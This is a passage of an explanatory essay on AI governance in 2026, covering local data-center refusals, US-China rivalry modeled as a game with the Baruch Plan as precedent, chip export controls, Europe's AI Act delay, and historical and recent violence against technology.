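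Politicians had begun to change their positions on data centers before anyone voted. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a full moratorium. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned in a memo that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one". If the committee was right, the belief that Husted lost his seat because of data centers will influence legislators whether or not it is true.

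### What a local refusal achieves

Supporters of data centers argue that they bring growth and tax revenue to stagnant regions. Voters partly agree. In earlier CBS polling, more people expected a data center to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Critics answer that the buildings create too few permanent jobs to justify the incentives states offer. Both can be right, because the benefit depends on the terms of the deal. A town that collects the full property tax on a billion-dollar building may gain a great deal, but a town in a state that has waived most of the tax may gain little and still have to live with the noise.

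Refusals also tend to move construction elsewhere. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal thought projects might shift to other states. If ten towns refuse a data center and an eleventh accepts it, the country gets the same computing power, and the eleventh town may be the one least able to organize. Refusals can benefit companies that already own data centers. According to The National Law Review, existing sites are likely to face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. That would make their owners bootleggers in Yandle's sense, even if they never asked for the rules.

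Local limits are a poor way to govern AI itself. A 25-megawatt cap treats a building that stores family photographs the same as one that trains a dangerous model, and people in Urbana can still use or be harmed by a model trained in Texas. A cap could also make national control harder. A company that can't build one 100-megawatt site might build five 20-megawatt sites in different towns, and Barnett's proposals for monitoring AI depend on keeping chips in a few large clusters.

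Refusals would slow AI only if they spread to the places where much of the new data center capacity is planned. Texas has about a quarter of the U.S. capacity due to open by 2030, so Hinojosa's moratorium could slow AI more than all 40 successful measures combined. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warned in August that more moratoriums could threaten AI investment and the stock market gains that depend on it. Companies could build abroad instead, but within days of the election Trump threatened to penalize those that did.

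## Does rivalry between countries make control harder?

A town that refuses a data center may only send it to the next town. Opponents of AI rules similarly argue that if the United States holds back its developers, China will take the lead, and the world will get the same technology from a government that Americans trust less. Kennedy backed an American supersonic airliner for a similar reason, but the United States lost little by abandoning the project, since the rival Concorde never earned back what it cost to develop.

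The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the rival is close behind, because a country with a long lead could slow down and still be ahead. The second is that the rival is unwilling to restrain itself, whatever the leading country does. The third is that being first is safe, because a country that won a race to build something uncontrollable would suffer along with everyone else.

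Even when a rival is close, some rules reduce a country's lead far more than others. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Suppose the lead is six months. If every new American model has to wait 30 days for a safety test while its developer works on the next one, the lead shrinks to about five months and stays there. A rule that slowed American progress by 10 percent would erase the lead in five years, and a complete halt would erase it in six months. People who warn that a rule will give China the lead should therefore specify whether it would delay releases, slow development or stop it.

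### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain a dangerous technology or race to build it. The first number in each cell is what the home country gets, and the second is what its rival gets.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Home country races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the home country gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the home country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could get by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

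The best choice can change if being first is not safe. If the technology also harms a country that builds it alone, that country might get 2 instead of 4. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races. But if both countries are holding back, neither gains by starting to race, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

However, neither country will hold back without some confidence that the other will too. If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 3p, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + p. Restraint is better only if p is above one half, and inspection matters because it can raise p.

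Inspection could deter cheating even in the first version of the game. Suppose inspectors catch a country that cheats with probability d, early enough for the other country to resume racing, so that both end up with 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, which is less than 3 whenever d is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss almost two thirds of cheating and still deter it. But if they discovered the violation only after the cheating country had won, that country would keep its 4.

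Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one expects a payoff of 2 from racing alone and the other expects 4, then without inspection the second will race, and the first will race because it expects the second to.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, had drawn up a plan. Its advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection would work, because uranium for a power station and uranium for a bomb go through many of the same steps. Inspectors would have to follow all of it and guess what each owner intended. The committee therefore proposed that a United Nations authority own every uranium mine and every dangerous plant. A country running its own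 mine or plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever its intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that none would gain an edge if the agreement collapsed.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* how the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan, made it harder to accept. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at once, while the United States would have given up little until later and could have withdrawn. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

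Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first renounce atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators. The Soviet Union argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

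Each plan therefore had a stage at which one side had restrained itself and the other had not. In the game, the restrained side then scores 0 and the other scores 4. Some losses would also have been permanent. If the deal had broken down after the survey, the Americans would still have known what the Soviet Union had.

Inspection caused the other deadlock. According to Time, the Russians objected that it could not be reconciled with national security. Foreign inspectors would have seen how weak the war had left the country, as well as anything it was hiding. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files showing that he did approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies that November, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak without such a proposal. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council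 system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The threat of a Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan.

A fairer sequence of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda by mid-1946. Because the two governments may not have wanted a deal, the episode is poor evidence of what two willing governments could achieve, though it does show how a plan can frighten the other side.

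The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the number of nuclear warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The superpowers did agree to limit some missiles in 1972. By then, they could count launchers by satellite without sending inspectors across a border.

### Could rivals check each other's AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, its methods are widely known, and its dangers are harder to picture than the destruction of a city. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more warheads, but they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

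Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, notes that a handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips and relatively few large data centers hold most of the computing power. Two governments could therefore count most of that power. They would find it harder to check military data centers, which neither would want to open, and to prove that they had no secret research program. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, since few people can advance the most capable models. As a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was off. This would be easy to check but would also shut down useful models.

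*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides draft treaty text and cites precedents from earlier agreements. Its commentary notes that a precedent shows only that governments can set up such a mechanism, not that it will work.

The terms also have to look fair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's technological advantage. A cap on AI training just above the level American companies had already reached would lock in the American lead, unless China could catch up first or use the American models.

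### Chips, copying and China's own rules

For now, the United States is trying to hold China back rather than bargain with it, but not consistently. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

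The dispute grew in November, when Huang resigned amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. American intelligence officials suspected her of being a Chinese asset. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and it did so 11 days after he left.

The Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. A rule described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) now requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies. The rule also formally ended a Biden-era system of worldwide licensing.

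Congress wants to go further, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that its leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction to the bills in July.

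Nvidia and other companies had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet just before Huang testified in December, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud customers to use its own tracking software. Similar technology could help verify an international agreement, though China would be unlikely to trust software that an American company controlled.

Rivalry is an argument for some controls as well as against others. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Nvidia has answered such critics by saying that its sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

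Export controls could also make restraint easier. A country with a 12-month lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, if it was willing to give up half its lead. But the controls are also a sign to China that the United States wants lasting superiority, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close behind, Chinese companies are less likely to overtake American ones than the narrow gap suggests, because a company that relies on copying can catch up with the leader but can't easily pass it. Faster American progress would also give Chinese companies better models to copy.

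China restricts AI at home too. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep out content the state forbids, and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. In 2025, China also made labels on AI-generated content compulsory. These rules protect the Communist Party's control of information more than they guard against catastrophe, so they don't show that China would accept a cap on training. But Chinese developers came within months of the leading American companies while subject to these rules, which is evidence against the claim that any rule will make a country lose the AI race.

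### Europe's postponement

Europe's leading AI companies are behind their American rivals, so European opponents of control worry that Europe will never catch up. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses who can get a loan. These requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral asked for a two-year pause. They said complex rules threatened industry's ability to use AI "at the scale required by global competition", as quoted in AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025).

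The Trump administration also pressed for changes to the AI Act, according to Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted looser rules for industrial AI because many products already had to meet separate safety laws. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, replied that moving all such products out of the act would split it into twelve separate compliance systems (IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* gives both positions).

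Digital-rights groups opposed any delay from the start in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). In Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, 127 organizations and unions called the planned changes a covert attempt to dismantle protections. Some lawmakers who had helped shape the act had already warned against weakening it under American pressure (Meyer, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, 2025).

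The Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to support it, and many French liberals and Socialists abstained (Szczepanski, *AI Omnibus*, 2026). The table shows the position in December 2026, based mainly on Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| **Bans on practices such as social scoring** | February 2, 2025 |
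| **Duties for developers of general-purpose models** | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| **Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes** | August 2, 2026 |
| **Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent** | December 2, 2026 |
| **High-risk systems used in hiring, credit, policing and similar fields** | December 2, 2027 |
| **High-risk systems in products such as toys and medical devices** | August 2, 2028 |

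The official reason for the delay was that some national authorities were not ready and the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. A system that reaches the market before the new date is generally exempt from the high-risk rules even after that date, unless its maker changes the design significantly, so companies have a reason to launch early. The changes did not satisfy critics of the act either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gained time.

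The executives had also wanted to delay the duties for general-purpose models, but Europe kept them. Those duties apply to the race to build the most powerful AI, while the rules Europe postponed, on hiring and credit software, have little to do with it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. American and Chinese companies must obey the same rules if they sell in Europe, though the rules may still weigh more on firms that sell mostly there.

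*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and is seeking a global agreement through the G7, G20 and UN. An open letter to EU leaders called for more capacity to verify what developers say about their models, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. If Europe learned to check those claims, it would also be better able to check another country's.

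### "Beat China" as a campaign argument

In American politics, the rivalry argument is most useful for attacking state laws. Representative Houchin used it to support federal preemption, and Leading the Future warned that laws like the one Alex Bores sponsored would help China win. The argument suits a campaign because it shifts the debate from companies' duties to patriotism, and because nobody can show before the election whether a rule would make the country lose its lead.

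The argument is riskier with voters who already think AI is moving too fast. Public First could also appeal to rivalry, because it supports export controls on chips.

A politician who opposes a 30-day safety test because it would give China time to catch up should be at least as worried about selling China hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The Trump administration warned that state laws would hold America back, but it approved those sales and, in June, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models for 19 days. It may have had good reasons for each decision, but fear of losing time to China can't explain them all.

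### When rivalry is a reason to act together

The rivalry argument is weak against rules that barely slow anyone down, such as a duty to report accidents, and against conditions of sale that foreign companies also have to meet. It is strongest against a long halt in one country while a close rival keeps going.

A country that stops racing may do some good even if its rival continues, provided the harm would cross borders. Suppose each of two countries that race has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If both race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If one stops, it falls to 10 percent. Stopping nearly halves the danger to that country, but it also gives the lead to its rival, which may use it badly. Whether the lower risk matters more than the lost lead depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much the country fears its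 rival, and people who agree about one often disagree about the other.

A treaty that binds both countries would avoid most of this problem. American CFC producers endorsed international limits for much the same reason. Rivalry is an argument against joint control only if inspection can't work or the rival would refuse any reasonable terms. Neither is certain for AI, since the United States and China have never tried to negotiate a verified limit on training. A legislature could pass a limit that took effect only once China had accepted the same one and inspectors could check it, and opponents of that limit would need a reason other than the fear of falling behind.

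## When do disputes over technology turn violent?

The best-known attacks on a technology began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, when stocking makers broke into workshops and smashed knitting frames. They called themselves Luddites, after a mythical leader named Ned Ludd. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and who hired workers without an apprenticeship. They did not object to the knitting frame itself, which was more than 200 years old and which they used to earn their living, though "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes machines. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth did attack newer machines that replaced them.

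Textile workers had tried lawful methods first. Woollen workers petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted machinery and protected apprenticeships, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers asked for a minimum wage in 1808, but the House of Commons refused. Trade unions were illegal and few workers could vote.

The Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 frames in the first three months, according to the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage in the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In March 1812 Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death, although the poet Lord Byron told the House of Lords that only absolute want could have driven the men to break frames. Early in 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

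Frame breaking in Nottinghamshire had mostly stopped by early 1812, when the stocking makers turned to a new petition. This suggests that some of them preferred to act lawfully when they saw a way to. But troops had arrived and many employers had raised wages, so the petition may not explain the lull.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The next great wave of machine breaking came from farm workers, who sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Between 1830 and 1832 they were involved in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities, across 45 counties. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, but a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five.

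Bad harvests, low wages and news of revolutions abroad also stirred unrest. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate threshing machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

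This comparison could understate or overstate the effect of machines on riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore predicted the number of machines in each parish from its soil, which fear of riots could not have changed. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay.

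Parishes with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than parishes with none, after adjustment for differences such as population density. If soil influenced riots only through machines, each recorded machine caused about

0.214 ÷ 0.033 = 6.5 riots.

The figure is too high to take literally, because the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the advertisements missed machines at that rate everywhere, each machine would have caused closer to 0.7 riots. The method also fails if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to riot for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth found no sign of this in earlier unrest, spending on the poor or the share of people who worked on farms, which makes their conclusion fairly convincing.

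Other jobs nearby seem to have reduced the violence. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers used to graze animals. Both findings are correlations, but they fit the idea that people riot less when they have another way to support themselves. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs.

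The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out. The riots may still have slowed the spread of the machines, although Toffler thought the drive behind technology was too powerful for "Luddite paroxysms" to stop. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades. The published article's abstract and conclusion leave this finding out, so it deserves some caution.

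### Crops and mail bombs

The people who destroyed genetically modified crops ranged from open protesters to arsonists. In 1999 Greenpeace volunteers openly cut down a field of trial maize in Norfolk, England. They hurt nobody, and a jury acquitted all 28 of criminal damage. The Earth Liberation Front, an underground network that had attacked the logging industry, went on to destroy crops at American university farms and also used arson. Lawful opposition was already working in Europe when Greenpeace acted, since supermarkets were removing modified ingredients and governments had stopped approving new crops.

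Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski's mail bombs killed three people and injured 23, among them computer scientists and a geneticist. He worked alone from a cabin in Montana, with no movement, union or campaign that could have negotiated on his behalf. His manifesto, which circulates online as the *Unabomber's Manifesto*, opens by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race". He had not lost a job to a machine, and no reform of a particular technology would have satisfied him.

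### Attacks and threats over AI

Soon after midnight on April 6, 2026, someone fired about 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. Gibson had supported a data center in a rezoning vote five days earlier, and the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026). Police had made no arrest when Scripps News reported on the case months later.

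Four days after the shooting, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building. They also say he carried a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI firebomber was trying to kill boss Sam Altman*).

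He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, set out in an FBI agent's affidavit (Villalobos, 2026, *Affidavit in Support of Application for a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant*). California prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that the defendant had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and acted during a mental health crisis. Courthouse News reported that the judge who kept him in custody accepted that he might be seriously ill but cited his lengthy planning. In July he had not been tried and was still awaiting a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

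Other incidents are easy to misread. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot fired from a car near Altman's home, but IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* reported no confirmed connection to the earlier attack. In Georgia, managers evacuated part of a data center after a written shooting threat. Police named no suspect or motive, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center*. The threat could have come from an opponent of AI or an angry employee.

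Threats are more common than attacks. Police in El Centro, California, arrested a 22-year-old over alleged online threats to a data center developer, and the district attorney was preparing charges, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that Illinois prosecutors charged two men in separate cases over Facebook threats. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in tears because of threats over a data center there.

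Protest groups have had to decide how to handle members who might turn violent. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies' offices. Stop AI said he had renounced nonviolence and that it had alerted the police. Other activists accept some attacks on property. In July 2026 members of Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center.

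### How much violence is there?

The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found hundreds of posts about data centers on X and Reddit over one year that contained threatening language, from harassment to direct threats of violence. It describes these as a small fraction of the opposition. Most direct threats were against buildings and equipment, few were against people, and many did not look credible.

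Lawful opposition is far more common than violence. Local governments have imposed more than 500 restrictions on data centers, and voters decided 41 local measures in one day. Before the Indianapolis shooting, more than a dozen Indiana projects had already lost their bids for rezoning.

The comparison with 1830 is also reassuring. England and Wales had about 14 million people during the Swing riots. The same rate of unrest among 340 million Americans would produce

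3,000 × 340 ÷ 14 = about 73,000 incidents.

The United States has had a handful of known physical attacks over AI in 2026. Counts of threats are less reliable, because some officials never report them and journalists look harder for them after a shooting.

Even a few threats can damage local democracy. In Emporia, Kansas, police carried a teacher out of a public meeting for clapping, and a video of it spread online. After leaders received threats, the city held two August meetings online and dropped public comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. The mayor said the threats did not appear to come from locals, so residents may have lost their chance to speak at those meetings because of outsiders.

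### No way to refuse, or everything at stake?

One explanation of violence is that people attack when they have no lawful way left to refuse a technology. Another is that they attack when leaders say everything is at stake, so that losing peacefully seems unacceptable. Only the second would explain attacks by people who still had a lawful way to refuse.

| | No lawful way to refuse | Total stakes |
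|---|---|---|
| **Who attacks** | People who have been harmed or expect to be | Anyone convinced of the danger, even without a personal loss |
| **When** | After petitions, votes or lawsuits fail | When warnings grow more extreme, even if lawful routes are open |
| **Likely targets** | Nearby machines, and officials who approved them | People thought to control the technology |
| **What would reduce it** | Fair hearings, votes and compensation | Leaders who reject violence and avoid exaggeration |

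The first explanation fits the Luddites and the Swing rioters well, but it fits the recent threats over data centers less well, because some went to towns where opponents had already won. The city council of Marshall, Michigan, received a death threat nine days after it passed a one-year moratorium, though nobody knows which side the sender was on. People from around the country sent abuse to Tyrone Township, also in Michigan, which had a moratorium and no data center in development.

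A defender of the first explanation could answer that people act on what they believe. The abuse in Tyrone Township began after a video showed officials refusing to say whether they had signed secrecy agreements with a developer. Viewers may have thought officials had already made the decision in private. But the explanation is hard to refute if it treats people who wrongly believe they have no say the same as people who have none. A fairer test would compare threats in towns that let residents vote on a data center with threats in similar towns that did not.

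Kaczynski fits the second explanation, since he thought industrial society itself was the disaster. Moreno-Gama may fit it too. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that, according to court documents, he wrote of "our impending extinction". Millions of people have heard that AI could end humanity and have attacked nobody, so the belief is not enough by itself to cause violence. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Veilleux-Lepage argues that fear of extinction leads to violence only when people also think institutions are too slow or too compromised to act. If Moreno-Gama did campaign peacefully first, his case would fit this argument. If he was psychotic, the two explanations may not help much in understanding him.

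Violence can look rational to people who believe humanity's survival is at stake. Someone who gives an attack a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity may think that chance outweighs any crime. But an attack can discredit the people who want controls on the technology. If it has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing a rule that would have saved humanity, it does more harm than good even by the attacker's own reasoning.

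None of this shows that warnings of extinction are false or that people should stop making them. Anyone who blames such warnings for violence should also object to Marc Andreessen calling the prevention of a life-saving AI "a form of murder", which makes his opponents sound like killers. Governments can also make violence more likely. Federal agencies are tracking what they call "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's summary of documents obtained by Wired. Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating ordinary opponents of AI as extremists would probably speed up the violence it was meant to prevent.

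### The search for scapegoats

Toffler wrote, "Sick societies need scapegoats." Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI might encourage people to look for them because, when someone loses a job or a benefit payment to an automated system, it is often impossible to identify one person who made the decision. Anger may then settle on whoever is visible.

Some targets had nothing to do with AI. The owner of a construction company in Cathedral City, California, received abusive calls in the middle of the night from people who thought his crew was building a data center. He told Scripps News that the crew was building houses.

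Most of the officials threatened over AI have been local ones, such as council members and commissioners, who can refuse a building permit but have almost no say over how companies develop AI. Nothing in the opposition to AI resembles the fascism Toffler feared, which would persecute scientists.
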